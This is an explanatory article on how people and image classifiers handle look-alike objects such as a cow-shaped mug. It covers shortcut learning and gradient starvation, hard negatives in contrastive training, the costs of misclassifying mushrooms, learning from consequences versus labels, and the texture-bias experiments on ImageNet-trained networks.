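# Look-alike objects and reliance on surface appearance in learned object categories

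## What look-alikes are and why they test a category

A look-alike is an object that resembles the members of a category without belonging to it. A mug shaped like a cow, for example, looks like a cow but works as a mug. People, animals and image-recognition software sort things largely by appearance, which usually works because most things that look like cows are cows. Look-alikes are the exceptions, and researchers use them to find out what a learner has picked up in learning a category.

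In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) compared a cow-shaped mug with a cow and an ordinary mug, and built eight more trios the same way (for example, a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring). The cow-shaped mug shares its size, function and use with the ordinary mug, and its appearance with the cow. Everyday photographs rarely separate appearance from identity, so a learner could identify cows almost perfectly by judging only whether something looks like a cow, and nobody would notice. Animals also tend to share properties other than appearance. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, a 2022 study, lists being alive, looking like an animal, being mobile, having agency and being unpredictable, and most animals have all five.

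A surface cue is a visible property that goes with a category but doesn't make anything a member of it. In *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines a machine that uses one such cue to tell trees from animals in clean, well-placed pictures. It runs a line across a critical part of each picture and counts how often the line meets the figure. Two or more crossings mean an animal, and fewer mean a tree. The rule never fails on ordinary trees and animals, but it classifies a stork standing on one leg as a tree and a tree with a forked trunk as an animal. The count is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training and fails when circumstances change.

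Harnad argues that asking whether something is an edible mushroom always implies a comparison with particular alternatives. People learn a category by telling its members apart from the things they might confuse with them, rather than from everything else, and the features they learn work only for those alternatives. Telling an adult rooster from a hen is easy, while telling male from female chicks takes years of training. A test of a category is therefore only as hard as the non-members in it, and look-alikes are the hardest non-members available.

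### Four cases of resemblance

Some look-alikes are similar kinds, meaning two natural or manufactured categories whose members look much the same. Harnad reads from a mushroom guide that pickers can easily confuse Caesar's mushroom, which is edible and highly recommended, with the poisonous *Amanita muscaria*. *Muscaria* differs in having warts on its cap, but rain may wash them off.

Imitations are look-alikes that somebody made to resemble something else, such as toys, statues, drawings and the cow-shaped mug. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) studies a large subgroup, animal-shaped or "zoomorphic" objects, such as a cuddly toy or a butterfly-shaped rattle. Archaeologists have found prehistoric pottery and jewellery with animal features. An imitation copies only some properties of the original,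 and its material, size or setting often reveals that it is an imitation.

Other look-alikes are accidental. An electrical socket can look like a face though nobody meant it to, and psychologists call the experience of seeing one there face pareidolia. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) collects five thousand pictures that produce this experience, and labels only about 47 per cent of the faces as accidental rather than designed. Whether a look-alike is an accident or an imitation depends on the maker's intention, which a photograph may not reveal.

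The reverse of a look-alike is a true member of the category that doesn't look like one. Harnad's one-legged stork is an animal without the cue that the machine relied on, and an *Amanita muscaria* after heavy rain is a poisonous mushroom without its warts. These are not look-alikes of their own category, but they belong in any test of it, because a learner who requires every surface cue before saying "animal" will reject some real animals along with many imitations.

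### Two errors, and the question behind them

A false acceptance is the error of taking a look-alike for a member of the category, and a false rejection is the error of taking a member for a non-member. If the category is "animal", Harnad's machine makes a false acceptance on the forked tree and a false rejection on the stork. The same mistake can be either kind of error, depending on the category. Taking a rain-washed *muscaria* for a Caesar's mushroom is a false acceptance for someone gathering Caesar's mushrooms and a false rejection for someone counting *muscaria*.

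Either rate alone is a poor measure, since a system that accepts nothing never makes a false acceptance. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, ran RetinaFace, a standard face detector, on thousands of regions in which Hamilton and colleagues' annotators had seen faces. It detected a face in about 1 per cent of them. This is an excellent result if the detector is used to count people in a room, but a detector used to collect pictures of objects that look like faces would miss about 99 in 100.

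The right label for a look-alike depends on what somebody wants to know. "Dog" is a fair label for a toy dog when a user is searching for pictures to put on a birthday card, but a wrong one when a vet's receptionist is booking an appointment. Bracci and colleagues showed the same pictures under two instructions, "does this image depict a living animal?" and "does this image look like an animal?" For the cow-shaped mug, the correct answers are no and yes. Harnad (2005) makes the point more generally in *To Cognize is to Categorize*. The same table is also furniture, hardwood and a piece of handiwork, and one may want to sort the same chicks by sex on one day and by species on another, so the object alone doesn't determine which sorting is correct.

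### How machines learn categories from pictures

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of points, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. An image classifier turns that grid into one score per category. The networks that Bracci and colleagues tested do this in layers. In the early layers, each unit multiplies the numbers in a small patch by its own set of weights and adds up the products. The network then sets negative results to zero, shrinks the grid and repeats these steps on the result. The last layers combine the results into the category scores, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

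At first the network's weights are arbitrary, and so are its answers. Training consists of showing it a labelled picture, measuring how far its scores are from the right answer, and nudging every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Bracci and colleagues' networks were trained this way on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, roughly 40 per cent of them animals. Nobody tells the network why a picture has its label. If cows always stand on grass in the training pictures, then relying on grass, outline or hide lowers the error, and training does not favour the feature a person would use to identify a cow.

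Before computing its scores, the network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture. Training tends to give pictures with the same label similar embeddings. Researchers can therefore test whether the embedding of a look-alike, such as the cow-shaped mug, is closer to those of cows or of mugs, even if the network has no category for "animal" or "object".

A classifier of this sort can assign only the categories on its list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, replaced the list with ordinary language. Their system, CLIP, is the best-known vision-language model, meaning one trained on images together with text. It learned from 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. One network turns the picture into an embedding, and a second does the same for the text. Both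 embeddings have the same length (512 numbers in one common version). Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs, so each picture has one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. The weights are adjusted so that the picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the right text's and away from the others. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how closely they align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

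Sorting a new picture then needs no further training. One writes a sentence for each category ("A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat."), computes the embeddings, and picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, this method performed as well as a well-known classifier trained on 1.28 million of the collection's own examples. Chatbots that accept images generate an answer in words instead of choosing from prepared sentences.

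Captions can help a model learn to tell look-alikes from real objects, because people sometimes write "toy dog" or "statue of a horse" where a category label would just be "dog" or "horse". But presumably people often write just "dog" for a toy too. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* that a CLIP-based picture search frequently returned drawings and other look-alikes when users had asked for the real thing.

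The wording of the question also affects how models classify look-alikes. Chen and colleagues gave several models pictures of illusory faces that people had read as animal, cartoon or otherwise non-human, and asked them to choose among five categories, one of which was "human". Given only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11 per cent of the pictures. The figure rose to 59 per cent when the instructions explained "human" as "a human face", and to 96 per cent when they also allowed human-like patterns. Under that last wording the model also called every plain patch of colour "human", so the 96 per cent is not evidence that it was responding to faces. The 59 per cent is better evidence, because under that wording the model never called a plain patch "human" and did so for only a quarter of the pictures after they had been cut into tiles and shuffled. Qwen2-VL scored a similar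 51 per cent under the "human face" wording, but it also called every plain patch "human". Both models are small and well behind the best systems of 2026, so their particular rates will not carry over, but tests of other models will still need controls like these.

### Labels and consequences

All of these systems learn from judgments that people have supplied. A mushroom picker could instead learn from the consequences of eating what they pick. Harnad remarks that with poisonous mushrooms this feedback is "somewhat dramatic" and may end the learning early, which is why most of us prefer an instructor, whose knowledge may go back to someone who did learn that way.

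Action-relevant feedback is a learning signal that comes from what happens when the learner acts on an object, rather than from a label supplied for it. In his later essay, Harnad treats this feedback as fundamental. He argues that categories are the different ways a creature behaves toward different kinds of things, such as eating some and fleeing from others, and that the creature acquires them by acting and finding out whether the action was right.

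This suggests the hypothesis that look-alikes should fool a learner less often if it learned the category from the consequences of acting on objects rather than from labels, because look-alikes respond differently from the real thing. For example, a cow-shaped mug gives no milk, and a toy dog doesn't eat. A learner that relied on outline alone would keep running into such failures, and each would push it toward a cue that separates the real thing from the copy. A learner whose teacher calls both real and toy dogs "dog" has no reason to look for such a cue.

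The closest thing to a worked model is in Wang and Laird's *A Computational Model of Functional Category Learning in a Cognitive Architecture*. They start from the observation that a venomous snake and a harmless one may look very similar but call for different treatment. Their simulated hunter meets 192 combinations of prey and weapon. Hunting earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, while avoiding the prey always earns 0. The hunter starts with a ready-made tree of visual categories (prey, four-legged prey, large four-legged prey, deer) and attaches an expected reward to every level. Broad categories dominate its early decisions because it gains experience with them fastest. When a broad category mixes successes with failures, the updates cancel out and narrower categories dominate instead. For example, a longbow works on every four-legged animal except the deer. The separate categories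 for rabbits and woodchucks hardly ever affect decisions, because the two animals never differ in outcome.

So consequences can change the categories a learner uses, but the data are synthetic and the simulation leaves out the snakes. Each kind of prey already has its own visual category, and all its members respond to a weapon in the same way, so the hunter never faces two things that look the same to it but behave differently. Avoidance also scores zero whether the hunt would have succeeded or failed, so the hunter learns nothing about what it avoids. This is selective feedback, which arrives only for objects the learner chose to act on, whereas labels provide feedback regardless of that choice.

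Harnad's mushroom example raises harder objections. He writes that whatever the source of the feedback, the learner still has to find features that will sort the next case without it. Being poisoned can't help someone tell two caps apart by sight if they have no visible difference, and a good teacher could point out any difference that does exist. Consequences can also come late. One group of the death cap's toxins acts only after 24 to 48 hours, and by then the eater has had several other meals that could explain the illness. Rules learned in one place may also fail in another. Harnad hesitates to eat with Russian neighbours in Princeton who pick their own mushrooms, because he worries that American woods have different look-alikes. He doesn't doubt that their rules worked at home, where they had tested them in the field.

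That last worry seems to me­thodologically minded readers the decisive one, and it sharpens the hypothesis.

A learner can easily reject look-alikes it saw in training. The claim worth testing is that a learner trained on consequences handles new look-alikes better than one trained on labels that carry the same information.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

From theory we can work out when labels and consequences carry the same information, but not whether they do for a given child or robot. Experiments on networks are the best evidence about causes, because the experimenter controls everything the learner has seen. Hamilton and colleagues point out that nobody can control which faces a person sees over a lifetime, but they could control what a face detector was trained on. Further training on human faces left its score on illusory faces at 9.8 per cent, and adding animal faces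 raised it to 16.7 per cent. Duyck and colleagues likewise trained copies of one network to group animal-shaped objects either with animals or with other objects, and each copy's embeddings grouped the objects as it had been trained to. These results show that a learning history is enough to produce an effect, but not that the effect arises the same way in the human brain.

Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, measured electrical activity at the scalp and found that the first responses to animal-shaped objects closely resemble responses to animals, while signs of what the objects really are appear later and are weaker. Because brain recordings like these track timing, they can separate a first impression from a correction, but they don't show whether the viewer learned to make the correction from labels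 or from consequences.

Studies of children can show which cues matter at which age, but children hear the names of objects as well as handling them, and experimenters can't separate the effects of the two afterwards. Artificial agents can learn from outcomes alone, though a programmer decides what those outcomes are. Laboratory studies of animals and adults come closest to a direct test because the experimenter can give one group labels and another group consequences for the same objects. These studies usually cover only a few simple categories over a short time. Systems in use encounter the real mixture of members and look-alikes, but so much varies at once that researchers can seldom tell from an error rate what caused the errors.

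## What labels and consequences can teach a classifier in principle

Only experiments can show whether consequences prepare a learner for new look-alikes better than labels do. But we can calculate how each kind of signal changes a classifier, and these calculations already rule out some of the benefits we might hope to get from consequences.

### From a label to a change in the weights

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of the cow-shaped mug a score of 2 for "cow", 1 for "mug" and 0 for "earring". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

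p(category) = exp(score of that category) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all categories

This gives "cow" a probability of 0.665, "mug" 0.245 and "earring" 0.090.

If the label is "mug", the cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "mug", so the loss is about 1.41. It would be 0 if that probability were 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training then needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to each category's score is the category's predicted probability minus its label, where the label is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others. For the mug, the three derivatives are +0.665, −0.755 and +0.090.

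Each score is a weighted sum of the network's features, so the gradient for a single weight is the same difference multiplied by the feature's value, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) shows. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient. If one feature measures whether the object has legs and its value is 1 for this picture, its weight toward "cow" falls in proportion to 0.665 and its weight toward "mug" rises in proportion to 0.755. If a feature's value is 0, its weights don't change. If the teacher had labelled the picture "cow", the legs feature's weight toward "cow" would have risen.

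### How a second cue gets left behind

The size of each step depends on how wrong the prediction was, which causes a problem when two cues are available. For example, a classifier might separate animals from objects by outline and surface. Outline has the value +3 for an animal shape and −3 for any other shape, while surface is +1 for something like hide and −1 for anything else. The two cues always agree in the training photographs. Both weights start at zero, so the classifier initially gives every picture a 0.5 probability of being an animal.

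Each step increases a cue's weight in proportion to the error times the cue's value, so the weight on outline grows three times as fast as the weight on surface. By the time an ordinary cow reaches a score of 4.6, the weights are 1.38 for outline and 0.46 for surface, and the probability of "animal" is 0.99. The error has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01, so the weight on surface now grows at a fiftieth of its original speed. A classifier with only the surface cue would have needed a weight of 4.6, ten times as much, to reach the same score.

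The cow-shaped mug has an outline of +3 and a glazed surface of −1, so its score is 4.14 − 0.46 = 3.68, which gives a 97.5 per cent probability of "animal". The surface cue alone would have identified the mug correctly, but training had almost stopped before that cue gained enough weight.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one of its experiments, the dog pictures were brighter than the cat pictures, and the network learned to tell them apart by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of the effect for very wide networks with two categories and two features. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't explicitly show gradients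 shrinking during training. The two-cue example does show this, though it is much simpler than a network.

A network may learn a starved cue weakly rather than not at all. Shah and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. All their networks relied on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task, treats the strongest components of the trained networks as their most important features, and finds that networks do learn something about the photograph.

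A few exceptions in the training data may not stop a classifier from relying on a cue that is usually right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always indicated the correct label. Another, ten times as large, agreed with the label in 90 per cent of examples, and the rest were random noise. The classifier got every training example right, but it scored under 40 per cent on a test in which the large cue agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. It had used the large cue for most of the training examples and had in effect memorised the hundred or so exceptions by their noise.

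One proposed explanation for reliance on shortcuts is that training with cross-entropy drifts toward the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with a safe margin. A cue ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight, so training favours it. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that also penalises scores for being too high reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

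Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, accept that account only in part, because in their analysis the preference for shortcuts persists when the loss controls the scores in this way. They trace it to the size and spread of the groups in the data. For a linear network trained on squared error, with the centres of the groups at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a group's direction is π ÷ (V + π), where π is the group's share of the examples and V is the average variance within groups. If the shortcut works for a group with 45 per cent of the examples and fails for one with 5 per cent, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05 when V is 1, and 0.98 and 0.83 when V is 0.01. Rare exceptions therefore have little influence when the examples vary a lot, as photographs do.

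Exceptions to a shortcut can still teach a network the true rule in some circumstances. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to judge whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. When the shortcut gave the right answer in 90 per cent of examples, two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the true rule in 23 of 30 runs. When it was right in 50 per cent, and so was useless, none of the 30 did. In their explanation, once a network has fitted the shortcut, the examples that agree with it produce almost no gradient. The exceptions produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much. One-layer networks had this imbalance in gradients too, but only one run in 60 learned the rule, so a network also needs enough capacity to use the signal. These are artificial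 tasks with more than 16,000 examples, and the results don't justify leaving look-alikes out of a training set.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the description needed for the data it fails to predict. More data can then rule out a trivial shortcut, because the description of its failures grows. If this is right, a list of ten memorised look-alikes may be shorter than a rule for them, but a list of ten thousand probably isn't.

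### Look-alikes as counterexamples

A hard negative is a non-member that the learner currently finds difficult to tell from a member. In the two-cue example, suppose the cow-shaped mug joins the training set with the label "object". Its error is 0.975, nearly a hundred times that of an ordinary cow. The next step lowers the weight on outline and raises the weight on surface. Real cows' scores also fall because they share the outline, so their errors grow again and push both weights up. The classifier accepts the cow and rejects the mug only once the weight on surface is more than three times the weight on outline.

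This does not help with a stuffed cow, which has both the outline and the hide. A classifier trained on one kind of counterexample learns the cue that separates that kind from the real thing, and a new look-alike may need a different cue.

Contrastive losses, the family to which CLIP's training belongs, apply cross-entropy to matches instead of categories:

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺/τ) + sum of exp(s⁻/τ) over the negatives) ]

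Here s⁺ is the similarity between a picture's embedding and that of its right partner, each s⁻ is the similarity to a wrong partner, and τ is a number called the temperature. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that the gradient on each s⁻ is proportional to exp(s⁻/τ). At a temperature of 0.07, a look-alike with similarity 0.8 gets more than 5,000 times the gradient of an unrelated picture with similarity 0.2, compared with only about three times at a temperature of 0.5.

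So the contrastive loss concentrates on look-alikes by itself, if the batch contains any. A random batch mostly contains wrong captions that a model can reject from the general scene, as *FineGen* (2026) notes, so the model can do well without learning much local detail. Networks can also lower a contrastive loss while discarding some useful features, as *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows.

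The obvious remedy is to choose hard negatives. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) draw negatives with a probability that rises with their similarity to the picture being compared. They prove that, in the limit of the hardest possible negatives, the best embedding maps each category to a single point and places each point as far as possible from its nearest neighbours, which is what one would want for look-alikes. However, the proof assumes that the negatives belong to other categories, and without labels the closest picture to a cow is probably another cow. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022) uses labels to exclude such false negatives.

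Manufactured negatives can also turn out to be correct. Changing "a happy dog" to "a playful dog" gives a caption that may still be true, so *FineGen* checks every candidate against the picture. Other negatives are close in meaning to the correct label but easy to tell apart from it by eye. *Semantic Hardness Is Not Visual Hardness* (2026) makes this point about sign language, where synonyms often look quite different when signed.

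Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, built negatives by mixing embeddings. Their small CLIP model classified 10.4 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly without these negatives and 7.6 per cent with the first recipe. Some of the mixtures were too easy to reject, and others contained part of the right answer. A recipe that mixed only wrong captions with each other or added noise to them, and kept the temperature fixed, reached 11.0 per cent, a small gain over the 10.1 per cent from ordinary training at the same temperature.

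In *Same or Not?*, Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence. They trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, to judge whether two photographs show the same physical object, using two versions of a set of 250,000 pairs. In one version, the non-matching pairs were look-alikes that human annotators had checked, such as two white vases of slightly different shape. In the other, they were random pairs, such as a mug and a fan. On household objects the model had never seen, its accuracy was 50.1 per cent before training, 51.1 after training with random pairs and 65.3 after training with look-alikes.

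Some of this carried over to other subjects. On animals and plants, which were not in the training set, training on look-alikes gave 68.7 per cent and training on random pairs gave 60.9. On landmarks and a separate test of birds, training on random pairs did slightly better. Labels can teach a model something about look-alikes it hasn't seen, so any claimed advantage of learning from consequences has to be measured against training on labelled look-alikes.

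### What a mistake costs

The discussion so far treats all errors as equally bad, which a mushroom picker can't do. Let p be the probability that a mushroom is edible, b the benefit of eating an edible one and c the harm from eating a toxic one, and let leaving it alone be worth 0. Eating the mushroom is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average, which is above zero only if p exceeds c ÷ (b + c).

Suppose 5 per cent of the mushrooms in a wood are toxic. A certain look occurs in 20 per cent of the toxic ones and 2 per cent of the edible ones. Out of 1,000 mushrooms, we would expect 10 toxic ones and 19 edible ones to have that look.

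| Mushrooms | Edible | Toxic | p(edible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 950 | 50 | 0.95 |
| With this look | 19 | 10 | 0.66 |
| With this look and passing a second test | 18.81 | 0.01 | 0.9995 |

A label-trained classifier picks the more probable category, so it answers "edible" for all 29 mushrooms with this look and wrongly accepts ten. If a meal is worth 1 and a poisoning is worth −100, eating is worthwhile only when the probability that the mushroom is edible exceeds 100 ÷ 101, or about 0.99. Eating a mushroom with this look loses the equivalent of nearly 34 meals on average, so the actor refuses. It would also refuse a mushroom picked at random from this wood, because the probability that such a mushroom is edible is 0.95, which is still below the threshold.

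The actor is safer, but it hasn't learned to tell the two kinds apart. It now makes 19 false rejections instead of ten false acceptances. It didn't need consequences to make this change, because anyone who knows b and c can apply the same threshold to the classifier's 0.66, as long as that probability is accurate. Some fungus-recognition contests penalize dangerous mistakes more heavily.

Telling the kinds apart takes another observation. Suppose a second test, perhaps a chemical one, passes 99 per cent of edible specimens and 0.1 per cent of toxic ones, whatever they look like. A mushroom that passes is edible with a probability above 0.999, so the actor eats it. The test raises the average value of a mushroom with this look from 0 to about 0.61 meals, so the actor should be willing to give up as much as that for it. If a poisoning did only as much harm as a meal does good, the same test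 would be worth about 0.34 meals. High stakes give an actor a reason to make a second observation, but a classifier that must answer from one photograph cannot make one.

The calculation assumes that the test is independent of the look. If toxic mushrooms with this look passed more than about 1.9 per cent of the time, p(edible) would fall below the threshold again. This is a concern with look-alikes because they may resemble the edible kind in several ways.

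For Wang and Laird's simulated hunter, learning from payoffs differs little from learning from labels. Success and failure have payoffs of equal size and opposite sign, so the hunter's threshold is one half, the same as for a classifier with two labels. The hunter compares the payoff with its prediction and changes the weight of every matching category in proportion to the difference, which is the label gradient with a payoff in place of the label. A venomous and a harmless snake that matched the same visual categories at every level would therefore get the same prediction, somewhere between the two outcomes. Wang and Laird acknowledge this limit, since functional categories in their account require non-perceptual properties.

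### Grouping things by what happens next

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has an exact criterion for which differences between situations matter. Two situations, or states, are bisimilar if they bring the same immediate reward and lead with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) gives an equivalent definition, that any sequence of actions is equally likely to produce any given sequence of rewards from either state. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) traces the idea to work by Milner and Park around 1980 on systems without rewards or probabilities.

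Under this definition, a Caesar's mushroom and an *Amanita muscaria* belong in different categories for anyone who might eat them, no matter how similar they look. They can share a category for someone who only photographs mushrooms and gets the same satisfaction from each. In principle, the definition also covers delayed poisoning. A death cap may bring the same reward at dinner as a good mushroom, but it leads to a different state two days later.

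An exact match is fragile, since the smallest difference in reward breaks it. Researchers therefore use a distance:

distance = c₁ × difference in reward + c₂ × distance between the probable next states

The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the present and the future, with c₂ below 1. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes training a network on pairs of states to reduce the squared difference between their embedding distance and their bisimulation distance. With c₁ at 1 and the payoffs above, eating an edible mushroom and eating a toxic one differ by 101 in reward alone, so training would move their embeddings far apart. It would also bring together the embeddings of two edible species that look nothing alike.

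The version that is most convenient for learning measures outcomes under a fixed policy, meaning the agent's current rule for choosing actions. If that rule is to refuse both kinds of mushroom, both earn 0 and lead to the same next state. Their distance is then 0, so training merges them, even though the agent would need to tell them apart if it later began eating mushrooms. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies another weakness, which is that the usual distance compares average rewards. A mushroom that is always worth 0 and one that is worth +10 or −10 with equal chances therefore have a distance of 0 if their next states match.

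Coarser groupings lose more distinctions. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists several, including one based only on the value of the best action. A hungry agent does best to leave both a stone and a toxic mushroom alone, so this grouping puts them together. Full bisimulation separates them because eating them has different effects.

All of this concerns states of the world, but an agent has only its observations. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* treats a stack of recent images as if it revealed the whole state. If two mushrooms produce identical images, the network must give them identical embeddings. The distance between those embeddings is then 0 even if the target distance is 101, and training cannot change this.

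### Feedback only from what one tries

Theorists call learning from selective feedback "apple tasting." In each round, the learner sees an object x and predicts 1 (taste it) or 0 (leave it). *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines a version in which the learner finds out the true label only after predicting 1, so it discovers every false acceptance but no false rejections. A set of possible rules counts as learnable if some strategy's expected number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the expected share of mistakes shrinks toward zero.

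Suppose exactly one of 50 similar kinds of mushroom is edible. A learner that receives a label every time can refuse every mushroom until it learns that one it refused was edible, so it makes only one mistake in total. A learner with selective feedback doesn't find out whether the mushrooms it refuses are edible. It can taste the kinds one by one and make up to 49 mistakes, or it can keep refusing and miss the edible kind every time it appears.

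Letting a learner choose which object to judge next doesn't remove the problem. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), learners have this choice, but when they predict 0, their record shows a star instead of the label. A common remedy is to taste a random sample of the items expected to be bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm of this kind to find errors that its system would otherwise never detect.

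Tasting at random is far more dangerous with mushrooms than with apples. At the payoffs above, each exploratory bite of a mushroom with the doubtful look loses the equivalent of almost 34 meals on average. A learner would have to eat several thousand toxic mushrooms to measure that one in a thousand of them passes the second test. About 300 safe meals in a row from mushrooms that pass would be enough to put the risk below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the learner would have to start eating before it knew that the test worked. A learner who stops tasting too early may keep a false belief permanently, which psychologists call a learning trap.

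### When a payoff carries more than a label

If eating a mushroom always brings +1 or −100, an agent learns from a bite only whether the mushroom is edible or toxic. A teacher who labeled the same mushrooms "edible" or "toxic" would give the same information, and would also give it for the mushrooms the agent refused to eat. So consequences have no built-in advantage over labels that draw the same distinctions. Payoffs also don't prevent gradient starvation. If outline predicts the payoff in training, the error shrinks as before, which leaves little signal for learning other features. Agents trained on reward do learn such shortcuts.

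Marsili and colleagues trained their model on look-alike pairs in two ways, by reward and by imitating another model's written explanations and answers. Reward did better, averaging 57.5 per cent against 53.8 for imitation. But the reward was 1 when the answer matched the label and 0 when it didn't, so the experiment compares two ways of training on labels. It can't show that consequences teach more than labels do.

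Consequences help when labels are too coarse, as when a teacher calls both toy dogs and real ones "dog". An actor can also use payoffs to set its decision threshold. Payoffs can make it worth turning over a photographed mushroom or cutting it open before deciding, because doing so reveals information that the photograph didn't contain.

Without that second look, a learner can't see any difference between the edible and toxic mushrooms that share the doubtful appearance. It can only accept all 29, refuse all 29 or pick among them at random, whether it learns from labels or from consequences. A fair experiment therefore has to give both groups of learners the same objects, the same chances to inspect them and the same distinctions. Otherwise, the group that learns from consequences may do better because it saw more.

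## Experiments on the visual cues that networks use

The two-cue classifier relied on outline and neglected surface because the example gave outline the larger values. Real photographs don't come with such values, so only experiments can show which cue a trained network uses. A network that relies on outline will probably accept a cow-shaped mug as a cow, while one that relies on surface will reject the mug but may mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about which cue their networks rely on, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure that reliance.

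### The cue-conflict test

Some findings didn't fit the then-common view that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Networks still recognised pictures after researchers scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. BagNets, which can use only small patches of a picture and never relate distant ones, also did surprisingly well on ImageNet.

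Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the two cues against each other in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the layered kind described earlier. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. Manufactured objects seldom have a distinctive surface, so the team typically used a picture of many of them together, such as one full of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks they were testing classified correctly.

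The team then used style transfer to repaint each object with a texture, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. This technique adjusts an image until the features a network computes from it match those of the photograph in layout and those of the texture picture in overall statistics. The team made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of them, the shape and texture come from the same category, so they don't conflict. Later papers, such as *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, use the other 1,200.

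Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to cut short any further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images, and the team calculated:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape rather than its texture, excluding answers that match neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, had a shape bias of 22.1 per cent, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

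Two control experiments became important later. In one, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but these people still gave many shape answers. In the other, the researchers cut the textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks preferred texture less strongly on these images, although the researchers considered them harder to interpret.

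Neither answer to the elephant-skinned cat is wrong, since no such animal exists. But the test is relevant to look-alikes because their outline and surface also often match different categories, as in the cow-shaped mug. These results suggest that people would call the mug a cow at a glance and ResNet-50 would not. People do realize it is a mug, however, so their first impression after a fifth of a second is a poor guide to what they finally decide.

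### Training on repainted photographs

If ordinary photographs can be sorted by texture, a network has little reason to learn anything else.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by creating Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph in ImageNet was given the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Brush strokes replaced textures such as fur and metal, but the large shapes mostly survived.

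Local texture is almost useless for classifying the repainted pictures. The BagNet with the smallest patches had the right category among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but when it was trained and tested on the repainted ones, this fell to 10 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79 per cent on the same test. Its shape bias was 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures and not from the design of the network.

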